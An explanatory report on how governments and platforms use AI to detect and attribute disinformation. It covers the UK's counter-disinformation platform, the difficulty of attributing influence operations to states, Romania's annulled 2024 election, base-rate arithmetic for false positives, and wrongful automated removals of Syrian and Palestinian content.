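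Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body, uses machine learning for similar work during a war. According to Odessa Journal's *How AI is shaping modern warfare and information battles*, its models track reactions on social media and look for unusual patterns in messages, bot networks that post in sync, and Telegram channels with artificially boosted popularity. The article, based on statements by the center's head, Andrii Kovalenko, adds that the Russian networks exposed this way are gradually being dismantled. It gives no error rates and no examples of a network that the models found first.

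### Britain's data platform

Much of the public record on Britain's Counter Disinformation Data Platform comes from freedom of information requests. The platform began in DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy. The department's *Counter-Disinformation Data Project Business Case* (2021) sought approval to spend £8.4 million on tools for sharing and analysing data across government. From the start, the project covered deliberate disinformation, manipulative behaviour and "false information spread inadvertently". The business case cited Russian disinformation after the Salisbury poisonings and false claims about Covid-19 as examples of the threat.

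DSIT later took over the platform. Its privacy notice, *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023), says analysts use the platform to follow disinformation narratives, study how they spread and spot attempts to manipulate public debate. The platform collects only public posts, and DSIT usually keeps personal data for no more than three months. The notice rules out automated decision-making and profiling.

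In February 2024, the department gave Faculty Science, a London AI company, a one-year contract worth £2,344,378 to develop and run the platform and host its data, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site. The minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament that Faculty was still developing the software in January 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). A second firm, the Global Strategy Network, was supplying analysis of online narratives.

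Documents released to the campaign group Big Brother Watch suggest that the tool could have wider uses. *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media* (Attenborough, 2025), published by the Free Speech Union, another campaign group, reproduces part of a Telegraph article about them. An executive summary said the tool focused on national security but could be "pivoted to focus on any priority area". Another document said analysts would use it to "find the most concerning posts" and tell policymakers and operations teams what might need action. The department told The Telegraph that officials would refer flagged posts to social media platforms.

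The Telegraph also reported that the government's teams were looking into people who posted about cancer treatments, masks and 5G. The 2021 business case discusses all three topics, but it does so by citing research findings and statistics on the harm false claims can do. This helps explain why officials wanted a monitoring tool, but it is weak evidence about whom they monitored.

The government and its contractor, Faculty, deny that the platform polices opinion. The minister Feryal Clark told parliament in March 2025 that officials use it to analyse narratives that bear on national security and public safety, not to restrict free expression (Clark (2025), in *Internet*). Faculty's chief executive, Warner (2025), wrote in *Fighting back against online foreign interference* that the platform cannot target individuals or determine what counts as disinformation.

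Even if these assurances are true, the platform can still shape what officials know. The public can't see how it picks out "concerning" posts. The department withheld in full two of the documents most likely to explain this, a discovery report and a product operating model. DSIT's *The Counter Disinformation Data Project* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that hostile states could use details of the platform's capabilities to refine their techniques. That worry is reasonable for a detection system, but withholding the documents also stops outsiders from checking how well the platform works.

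### Whom the British units had monitored

People distrust these assurances partly because of what the government's monitoring units did during the pandemic. Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth* reports that the Counter Disinformation Unit, which DSIT later ran, and a separate Rapid Response Unit collected lawful criticism of the government. An "Election Disinformation Report" included the Green MP Caroline Lucas because she had called Boris Johnson a liar. The units also analysed critical comments by the then opposition leader Keir Starmer, the Conservative MP David Davis and journalists including Peter Hitchens. The Rapid Response Unit monitored the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan, who had questioned the modelling behind a lockdown. The Telegraph reported that Alex de Figueiredo, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, was labelled a potential source of misinformation for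 asking whether all children needed a Covid-19 vaccine.

These cases show what officials had been willing to classify as disinformation. If the same officials write the platform's search terms or label its examples, the software will search for the same kinds of content. Big Brother Watch does not show that an AI ranking picked out any of the people in these cases.

The government maintains that the unit studied narratives rather than people, on topics that ministers had approved. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, looked into the unit after a newspaper report and closed the case in August 2023 without further action. Its letter, ICO (2023), relied on information from the department and noted that the unit had a privacy notice, an impact assessment and a compliance policy. The case concerned data protection law, which doesn't settle whether criticism of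 a lockdown belongs in a disinformation report.

In October 2023 the unit became the National Security Online Information Team. Its new internal policy, which Big Brother Watch obtained, is stricter in several ways. Staff must search for content rather than individuals, and they need ministers' agreement for sustained monitoring of a subject. They may not flag posts by journalists, political parties or elected officials to platforms. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) objects that ordinary citizens get no such protection, and that the policy exempts only "genuine political debate" without making clear who decides what is genuine.

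The same article reports that the number of posts flagged to platforms fell by 95% after the group published its investigation. Big Brother Watch credits its own campaign, though the end of the pandemic probably explains some of the drop. Monitoring of domestic controversies may have continued. In August 2025 the Telegraph reported, citing emails, that the unit had monitored criticism of "two-tier policing", the claim that British police treat some groups more leniently than others.

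A new UK body may soon take over some of this work. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence in September 2026 to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. Its powers are still unclear, but the plan sounds broader than the remit of Viginum, the French agency that acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts or similar deception. In *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, Jake Hurfurt (2026) of Big Brother Watch warns that the centre could drift into watching domestic critics, as he says the army's 77th Brigade did during the pandemic. He acknowledges that the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, had already responded to such fears by saying the government is "not interested in policing domestic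 political dissent".

### A disputed case in the United States

In the United States, two academic associations sued over a social media surveillance programme called "Catch and Revoke". They alleged that it used AI to flag speech critical of Israel, and that people it flagged faced arrest, visa revocation and deportation, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025). A federal court in Massachusetts let the main claims proceed and, after a trial in July 2025, found that officials had unlawfully targeted noncitizens over pro-Palestinian speech. The government relied on a 1952 law that allows it to deport people whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests* explained. On 22 January 2026 the judge declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and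 set it aside. He also ordered a "sanction" to help the associations' members challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court put that part on hold, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Both sides' appeals were before the First Circuit in August 2026, according to a brief from the AAUP (2026), one of the two associations. The January order rested on viewpoint discrimination, so it doesn't establish how any software rated a person or how often it was wrong. In a separate lawsuit, a May 2026 complaint published by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, alleges that the government uses AI to monitor the opinions of visa holders and permanent residents.

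## Can AI tell which state is behind an influence operation?

Saying that Russia is behind a suspicious campaign involves three separate claims: that the accounts are working together, that someone abroad is running or paying for them, and that the Russian government directed the work. Software is good at detecting whether accounts are working together, but strong evidence of this is easily mistaken for evidence of the other two claims.

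In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how closely groups of Telegram channels synchronised their original posts, using ten-minute windows. A score of 1 means the posts were no more synchronised than the channels' weekly rhythms would predict. A group of 23 channels associated with Iranian news outlets scored 1.48, as did a group of 20 channels advertising cryptocurrency.

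It is harder to tell whether a campaign is foreign. A VPN hides where someone logs in from, and a foreign sponsor can hire local influencers who post from home. Even a confirmed foreign location doesn't show who gave the orders. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg "troll farm" that targeted American voters in 2016, did not belong to the Russian government but probably acted on its behalf or instructions, according to *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022). This separation let President Putin distance himself from the IRA.

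### The attribution framework

Pamment and Smith wrote their report for two research centres, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. Their framework sorts evidence into three kinds:

- Technical evidence consists of digital and financial traces, such as who registered a website, which server hosts it and who paid for its advertising.
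- Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, including when they post, whom they impersonate and how they pass a story from outlet to outlet.
- Contextual evidence concerns what the material says, when it appears and whom it benefits.

Each kind of evidence can come from open sources, from data that platforms and other companies hold, or from classified intelligence. Before accusing anyone, investigators also make a legal and ethical assessment of whether naming them is proportionate, would expose a secret source or could lead to a lawsuit.

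*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework on real campaigns in January 2026. Its examples show how much the strength of technical evidence varies. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for substitute websites. They counted a site as RT's only if it matched at least two technical indicators. Some sites used RT's name servers, which direct visitors to the right machine, or shared its Google Analytics account. A program can run these checks on thousands of sites, and two matches are hard to explain innocently.

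The evidence about another site, fondfbr.ru, is much weaker. The site shares a server address with about 1,700 others, hides its owner's name and uses a free security certificate that is renewed about every 90 days. Smith and colleagues accept that harmless sites often have these features too. The strongest evidence is the site's public association with a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. A program that only counted suspicious features would give the certificate too much weight.

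Behavioural evidence, such as the order in which outlets publish a story, can show that its claimed source is false. In one case, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets reported a made-up clash between Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers. Some cited the news agency RIA Novosti, which cited the Telegram channel of a propagandist, Andrey Marochko. But the state agency TASS had published the story before Marochko posted it. Software can easily detect such a reversed order if the timestamps are reliable.

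Contextual evidence is the easiest to misread. Asking who benefits can help, but Pamment and Smith warn that operators can design a campaign to make someone else appear responsible.

The best evidence is usually not public. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made their own attribution. Another 26 repeated someone else's, ten added evidence to an outside attribution, and four made none. Most of the attributions ultimately rested on data held by platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, which did not release the technical records. An AI system trained on published attributions is therefore learning from conclusions that outsiders often couldn't check.

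### Confidence and the degree of state responsibility

Investigators attach a confidence level to their conclusions, but organisations define these levels differently. The British government's scale expresses likelihood, so "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) ties its levels mainly to the quality of the information. High confidence generally means that good information supports a solid judgement, which may still be wrong. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary to support a solid judgement. If a program outputs "85%", users need to be told whether the figure refers to likelihood or information quality, and someone needs to check how often its 85% judgements turn out to be right.

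The framework also uses a scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey developed for cyberattacks. Smith and colleagues adapt its ten stages to influence operations.

| Stage | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the operation |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Wants to stop it but lacks the laws or the means |
| Ignored | Knows about it and takes no official action |
| Encouraged | Encourages outsiders who control the operation |
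| Shaped | Gives those outsiders some support, such as informal coordination |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often in secret |
| Ordered | Directs outsiders to act on its behalf |
| Rogue-conducted | Has officials who run it without the government's approval |
| Executed, integrated | Runs it directly, with state staff and resources |

The stage matters because it guides the response. Smith and colleagues suggest that state-shaped activity may merit a diplomatic protest, while a state-integrated operation can justify sanctions or legal action, to which the accused state may respond. But the visible campaign can look the same at several stages. Distinguishing "coordinated" from "ordered" probably requires private evidence of command and control, which analysis of public posts cannot supply.

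### One case from start to finish

The 2026 report's fullest example is a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. The country's Centre for Strategic Communications, which co-published the report, examined the topic with Osavul, whose AI platform processed the data. They gathered more than 130,000 messages in Ukrainian and Russian from the second half of 2023. Analysts then identified 86 incidents, each with at least six messages on a shared theme. Recurring claims included that President Zelensky was personally corrupt and that Ukraine was reselling Western weapons.

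In the technical work, analysts looked for signs of central control. In a subset of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes. They traced many of these posts to one channel, Politika Strany, and found that channels posing as local Ukrainian media had forwarded them. The Osavul platform identified 462 Russian-affiliated sources and 223 bots.

The behavioural evidence included comments under posts by well-known Ukrainian media. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments accusing Zelensky and the United States of profiting from military aid. The wording matched templates that a Russian Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia had handed out. This is some of the strongest evidence because it connects the comments to written instructions.

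The analysts compared the claims with Russian state messaging and looked at the timing. The volume of messages rose after Zelensky's visit to the United States in December 2023, when Western aid was under scrutiny.

Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence (80% or more) that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. They acknowledged that they had no records of payments or contracts, and that some people spreading the material may not have known its origin.

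The last column of this table covers what current software could do, which is more than it did in this case.

| Step | Result in the corruption case | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect messages | More than 130,000 | Nearly all of it, once people choose the topic and sources |
| Form incidents | 86 | Most of the grouping, with human checks |
| Technical evidence | Fast reposting, a common source, 223 bots | Measure timing, trace forwards and flag likely bots |
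| Behavioural evidence | Fake local media, comments copied from templates | Match texts and suggest which techniques the operators used |
| Contextual evidence | Russian themes, well-timed peaks | Compare themes and dates, but not establish motive |
| Confidence | High | Produce a number, which people must test on known cases |
| State responsibility | Shaped to coordinated | Compare evidence with the criteria, but not supply missing orders or contracts |
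| Legal and ethical assessment | None published for this case | List the risks, leaving officials to decide whether to accuse |

Software can therefore gather and organise much of the evidence. A language model could also draft the final assessment, probably in fluent prose. But fluent prose can hide weak reasoning, and there are a few weaknesses in the reasoning in this case.

One problem is circular reasoning. The analysts labelled incidents pro-Kremlin partly because the messages fitted the Kremlin's line, then used the similarity between those messages and Russian state messaging as contextual evidence of Russian involvement. The way they chose the incidents guaranteed some of that similarity.

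Another problem is double counting. Smith and colleagues base their high confidence on several "independent evidence classes", but simultaneous posting appears under both technical and behavioural evidence. If a program treated it as two separate findings and multiplied the odds, its confidence would be too high.

The 80% figure is also ambiguous. It counts as "high" on one of the scales the report compares and "very high" on two others, and the case doesn't specify which scale it uses. These problems don't rule out Russian involvement, and the comment templates are hard to explain without it, but they should make a government hesitate to feed the 80% into an automated sanctions or takedown system. Because Ukraine was the target of the campaign, it would also be valuable for people outside its government to repeat the analysis.

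### How often does the EU name a state?

Even the EEAS, a well-resourced diplomatic service, attributed only 35% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, 29% to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65%, about 350 incidents, remain unattributed, although they show signs of coordination with channels linked to known Russian or Chinese networks.

These figures don't measure how much of the world's manipulation comes from each country. The EEAS warns that its data are a "selective, time-bound sample" and may not represent these actors' overall activity. It doesn't monitor every region or language, so an operation by a third state in an unmonitored language could be missing altogether. X accounted for 88% of the observed content, which the EEAS attributes partly to easier access to data there.

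Of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often, official state channels and state-controlled outlets made up 9.5%, and another 4.5% had links to a state. The remaining 86% were hard to attribute because they were only "state-aligned", meaning that they served a state's interests without a proven connection to it.

Software that sorted the 350 open cases into "Russia" and "China" might get many of them right, but it could not label a case as neither.

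### Recognising an operation by its working habits

Research on posting habits provides the most direct test of whether software can identify an operator. Operators can easily change their topics and invented identities, but their working routines may be harder to alter.

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the IRA. Its best classifier used users' actions, such as starting a thread or replying, and ignored what they wrote. It reached an F1 of 0.949, averaged over the two classes, compared with 0.912 for a text-based classifier. With only three recorded actions per account, the best behavioural method still scored 0.914, while the text method fell to 0.742. These are strong results for telling trolls from ordinary users, but they can't show whether the method distinguishes one state from another, because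 all the trolls came from a single operation.

In November 2026, Tian and Rizoiu tested whether AI can tell which state is behind an influence operation. They used archives of accounts that Twitter had attributed to Russia's Internet Research Agency and to operations from Iran, Venezuela and China, along with a set of ordinary accounts. For each account, they gave their models only the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost.

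The method works in four steps:

1. Software turns an account's history into a sequence of symbols. Each symbol combines one of the three actions with one of up to ten ranges for the time since the previous action, which gives up to 30 symbols.
2. One model learns to predict the next symbol for a single operation, such as Iran's.
3. A second model learns to do the same for ordinary users.
4. The software compares how well the two models predict a new account's behaviour.

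The comparison produces a score:

score = average of log(P_operation ÷ P_ordinary)

P_operation is the probability the operation's model gave to the action the account took next, and P_ordinary is the probability from the ordinary users' model. Suppose an account reposts something within a minute, and the operation's model gave that a 30% chance while the ordinary users' model gave it 3%. The ratio is 10, so this action adds about 2.3 to the total before averaging. A score above zero means the account behaves more like the operation than like ordinary users.

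Every model separated every operation from ordinary accounts almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.96 and 1.0. But when Tian and Rizoiu tested whether each model ranked its own operation above the others, the AUC ranged from 0.24 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. The 0.24 came from the Venezuelan model, which scored a Venezuelan account above an IRA account only 24% of the time. The Iranian model also tended to rank IRA accounts above Iranian ones.

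This is possible because the score rises with any behaviour that is common in the operation and rare among ordinary users. If fast reposting were typical of Venezuelan accounts and even more typical of the IRA's, for example, the Venezuelan model would score the IRA accounts higher than the Venezuelan accounts it was trained on. Much of what the models learned was indeed posting speed, as differences between the models closely followed differences in how quickly accounts posted.

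Time of day was no more reliable as a clue. The IRA kept Moscow office hours, which overlap with the working hours of the Iranian accounts, and a simple model of the IRA's hours separated the two barely better than chance (AUC 0.52). The model also tended to score accounts from the GRU, Russian military intelligence, as a closer match to IRA hours than the IRA's own accounts. The GRU and the IRA are both Russian, so a match on office hours might suggest a time zone, but it can't identify the organisation.

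### What changes when both operations are known

In the same study, however, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model trained on labelled accounts from two operations at once could usually tell them apart. Using posting hours alone, the simpler type of model achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97 across all six pairs of operations, and a more flexible type achieved 0.95 to 1.0. For the IRA and Iran, the simpler model's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91.

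So posting habits do contain information about who operates an account. The earlier models had learned to distinguish an operation from ordinary users, while the paired models learned to distinguish two operations from each other. A paired model could help an investigator who already knows that an account belongs to either the IRA or the Iranian operation work out which one it is.

Investigators rarely have only two suspects. If a state missing from the training data launches its first campaign, a model trained on operations by Russia's Internet Research Agency and Iran can only attribute it to one of those two, and may do so with high confidence. Training on more known operations would add more possible answers, but the new state would still not be among them. An operator who wants to frame Iran could also post during Tehran working hours.

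Tian and Rizoiu also tested four models on accounts run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. There were only 30 of these accounts, and none had been used in training. They posted an unremarkable 3.6 times a day, yet all four models separated them from ordinary accounts with an AUC of at least 0.96. That is excellent detection, but a ministry that had only the Iranian model and took a high score to mean Iran was responsible would have blamed Iran for a Russian operation.

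A useful attribution system would need to be able to return "unknown", and its developers would need to test this ability on operations kept out of training. The scores above don't measure it.

Even the paired results may be too optimistic. Twitter's archives cover different periods and accounts with different roles, so a model may partly learn to recognise the archive rather than the organisation behind it. Posting habits also change over time. Up to 2017, accounts in the Chinese archive made 55% of their posts in their six busiest hours, but in 2019 the share was 99%.

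A model trained on the habits of Twitter accounts also worked fairly well on Reddit, where it ranked IRA accounts above ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the best text-based method. But the threshold did not transfer, because a cut-off that flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts. Tian and Rizoiu recommend using these signals for screening and say the signals "do not establish who runs an account".

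### Romania's annulled election

Romania shows that attribution remains hard even when a state uses its full intelligence services. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote in December, before the second round was complete.

Humans, not AI, made this attribution. Intelligence officers wrote the assessments, the president declassified them, and judges made the decision. The court's ruling mentioned AI as something used improperly in the campaign, not as a way of identifying who was behind it.

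The declassified documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu. They also described more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and included an assessment that the attackers had the resources of a state. Romania's foreign intelligence service said the country was a target of aggressive Russian hybrid action. However, the published documents did not trace the TikTok accounts to a Russian agency.

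Later that month, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. Snoop cited findings by the tax authority. The party, then part of the governing coalition, denied that it had meant to help him.

If Snoop's account is right, a domestic actor paid for at least part of the coordinated activity. Software that flagged those influencers for posting similar messages would have correctly detected coordination, but an official who took the flag as proof of a Russian operation would have been wrong about that part of the campaign. Russia could still have run or supported other parts.

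Two years later, the official explanation is still incomplete. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, promised a report on the annulment. According to *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan* (Popescu and Vochin, 2026), by August 2026 he had widened the report's scope to two decades of Russian hybrid activity. It was still unpublished in September, when he explained the delay to reporters (Ionescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul*).

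On 27 November 2026, Dan said that the vote had been annulled because of undeclared campaign spending and that Russian influence was not the legal ground (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*; Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Six days later, he said that Georgescu did have connections with Russia and that the report would detail them (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). The two statements are compatible because a court can annul an election over undeclared spending without deciding where the money came from, and a candidate can have Russian contacts without Russia having run his TikTok campaign.

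In November the nationalist opposition party AUR presented its own account, a report of more than 400 pages that accuses the court, the secret services and the European Commission over the annulment, according to Rachieru (2026), in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*. AUR is a party to the dispute, so its accusations need independent support as much as the government's do.

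Two criminal cases are also open, and neither has yet settled who ran the online campaign. In one, Georgescu is on trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others for alleged actions against the constitutional order. The High Court cleared the case for trial on 6 August 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*), and hearings began on 9 September. Prosecutors allege that, after the annulment, Georgescu and Potra discussed a plan to turn protests in Bucharest violent (Mediafax, 2026, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*). Even a conviction on that charge would not show who was behind the TikTok accounts, because the alleged discussion came after the election had been annulled.

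The other case concerns the annulment itself. Prosecutors opened it in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints, and in October they confirmed that they had not yet named a suspect (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*).

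## How often are innocent people and outlets flagged?

A system can wrong people by flagging accounts that aren't part of any hostile operation, even if it never names a state as responsible. How often this happens depends as much on how rare hostile accounts are as on how good the detector is.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector examines N accounts and a share p of them, the base rate, is hostile. If the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, it flags r × p × N hostile accounts and f × (1 − p) × N ordinary ones. Dividing the hostile flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

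precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

Tseng and colleagues tested their AI agent on Moldovan Telegram comments from 30,297 accounts, of which 584 were verified bots. That share, 1.9%, is a realistic base rate. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate for a detector tested with Twitter data and simulated opponents. Applying those rates to Telegram gives only an illustration, but if a ministry's detector matched them, it would flag about 496 of the bots and 2,971 of the 29,713 ordinary accounts. Its precision would be 14%, meaning that about six in seven flagged accounts would belong to ordinary commenters.

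The list of verified bots is probably incomplete, but even if the roughly 30 extra accounts the agent found were all among the 2,971, precision would rise to only 15%.

The same error rates give very different results in a laboratory test and on a large platform. The numbers of accounts in the first and last rows of this table are invented.

| | Hostile accounts | Ordinary accounts | Hostile flagged | Ordinary flagged | Precision |
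|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,250 | 500 | 89% |
| Moldovan commenters | 584 | 29,713 | 496 | 2,971 | 14% |
| Large platform | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 4,250 | 999,500 | 0.4% |

If the government wants 90% precision on the large platform, with recall still at 85%, the system can make only about 472 wrong flags alongside its 4,250 correct ones. Its false-positive rate would have to be 472 ÷ 9,995,000, or about 0.005%, roughly 2,000 times lower than 10%.

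A rate that low is hard to verify. If developers test a detector on 10,000 ordinary accounts and it flags none, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.005%, they would need to test about 60,000 ordinary accounts without a wrong flag.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of ordinary accounts wrongly flagged. If another test kept 90% of the flagged Moldovan bots and cleared 95% of the flagged ordinary accounts, about 446 bots and 149 ordinary accounts would remain, and precision would rise from 14% to 75%. This only works if the two tests make different mistakes. If both react to short, repeated comments, the second will mostly confirm the first one's errors. An analyst who has already seen the machine's score may do the same.

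### Britain's claim of 99.995% accuracy

In February 2018 the British government announced a figure close to the one this arithmetic requires, when it unveiled a tool for finding propaganda videos by Daesh, also known as Islamic State or ISIS. Tests had shown that the tool could detect 94% of the videos with 99.995% accuracy, according to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*. Platforms could build it into their upload process and stop most of the videos before anyone saw them. The developer, ASI Data Science, received £600,000 of public money, according to Business Insider's *The UK government has developed AI so powerful it can block 99.99%*. The company later renamed itself Faculty and built Britain's Counter Disinformation Data Platform.

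The Home Office explained that if the tool analysed a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need additional human review. If that means 50 harmless videos, the false-positive rate is 0.005%. Precision still depends on how many of the million are Daesh videos, a number missing from the announcement:

- With 100 Daesh videos, the tool would catch 94 and wrongly flag 50, for a precision of 65%.
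- With ten, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag 50, for a precision of 16%.
- With one, precision would be below 2%.

"Accuracy" normally means the share of all items a system judges correctly, so it is a poor measure for rare content. If 50 videos in a million were propaganda, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.995% accurate.

The Home Office described having people review the flagged videos, and fifty per million is a manageable number. The risk comes from blocking them at upload without review. Random videos are also an easy test, because few of them resemble propaganda. ASI claimed that its tool could tell news from propaganda almost perfectly, but showing this would require testing it on many news reports that contain Daesh footage.

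### Why measured rates fail in use

Developers usually measure error rates on accounts or posts that resemble the ones used in training. Tian and Rizoiu trained one conventional detector on 12 Twitter campaigns. On balanced test sets, where guessing would score about 0.5, its F1 was 0.90 for campaigns represented in the training data and 0.62 for operators that were not. At least 60% of the posts in each campaign were also in English. Moldovans comment mostly in Romanian and Russian, so the 14% in the earlier example could easily be too optimistic.

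Language and habits also change, especially in a war. Ukrainians call explosions in Russian-held areas "bavovna", or cotton, a pun on a Russian word that can mean either "bang" or "cotton". A system trained on pre-war text would have no basis for linking cotton to an attack. Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest how quickly a detector can become outdated. When they withheld the 2020 campaigns from training, the conventional detector's F1 on 2021 campaigns fell from 0.74 to 0.55. Accuracy also falls when a detector is moved to another platform. In Tian and Rizoiu's cross-platform study, the AUC of text-based detectors fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 when they were trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit.

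Harmless items are hardest to classify when they report on hostile ones. A joint paper by EFF, Syrian Archive, and Witness, three groups that work on digital rights and human rights evidence, says that a company might train an extremism classifier on a large set of ISIS videos. Footage from a witness to an ISIS execution can show the same flags, weapons and bodies, so the classifier might flag it too. The paper adds that it can be difficult to work out why such a system made a mistake.

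### War-crimes footage from Syria

YouTube began using machine learning against extremist videos in 2017. Its removals for violent extremism more than doubled, and in one month software found over 75% of the removed videos before any viewer reported them, according to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*. Around 180 channels connected with Syria closed in the months after the rollout, The New Arab reported, citing a co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of crimes by all sides.

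One of the accounts YouTube deleted belonged to Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group that documented abuses by Islamic State. YouTube later restored it with the Syrian Archive's help. By 2021 the archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, only a fraction of those removed, according to the Kurdish news site Rudaw.

The archive runs a script each month to check whether the original posts are still online. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that by May 2020 it had found more than 350,000 missing YouTube videos, up from 200,000 a year earlier. The share of Syrian human rights footage that had disappeared had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of 2020. Some owners may have deleted their own videos, so the restorations are better evidence of error than the disappearances. Neither count gives YouTube's precision, because the archive didn't count the propaganda that YouTube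 removed correctly.

Courts can lose evidence when automated tools remove videos of war crimes. According to EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools*, the Syrian Archive found social media videos of killings in Libya that the International Criminal Court relied on to prepare an arrest warrant.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts during the May 2021 conflict

Meta hired the consultancy BSR to examine its moderation during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. BSR's review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed posts and penalised accounts in both Arabic and Hebrew, and had also left up incitement and hate speech against Palestinians, Israelis and Jewish communities elsewhere.

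After adjusting for the number of speakers, BSR found more wrongful removals in Arabic than in Hebrew, while Hebrew posts that broke the rules seemed more likely to stay up. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers might make more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic, and that posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. It offered both as possible causes for Meta to investigate, so the review doesn't establish how much of the problem came from software.

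Some mistakes were clearly human. A contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta then hid the hashtag from its search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, where clashes were in the news.

Caseloads rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to handle them. Each removal added a "strike" to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts lower in other people's feeds. Users who didn't appeal a wrongful removal kept the strike.

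BSR published no error rates. It had no reliable count of how many posts in each country broke the rules, and it considered Meta's internal data unsuitable for detailed publication.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it considered already in place by September 2022. Since November 2024, Meta has used a new system meant to send Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gave no before-and-after figures.

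Meta decided to take no further action on four recommendations. One was to tell users exactly how a post broke the rules, which Meta says it already does in the vast majority of cases. Another was to track hate speech by the group it attacks. Meta is still working on a way to count the posts it removes under its own rules after a government complains about them. Until it publishes that count, outsiders can't tell how many wrongful removals began with an official's request.

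### What European platform reports show

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish error figures for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The figures for five of them, shown below, are self-reported and cover all kinds of rule-breaking, including nudity and scams.

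| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy while missing almost half of the content that broke its rules. This is possible because harmless posts are so numerous that the errors disappear when Facebook rounds the accuracy figure. If YouTube's three figures all describe the same sample, about 1.1% of the items in it broke the rules, and a program that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube's recall, the share of rule-breaking items that were caught, is so low that the company may have used an unusual definition.

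TikTok may also have reported the automated share of its enforcement actions as recall. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts that share at 93.8%, the same figure TikTok reported as recall. But the share of removals made by software doesn't show how much harmful content both software and staff missed.

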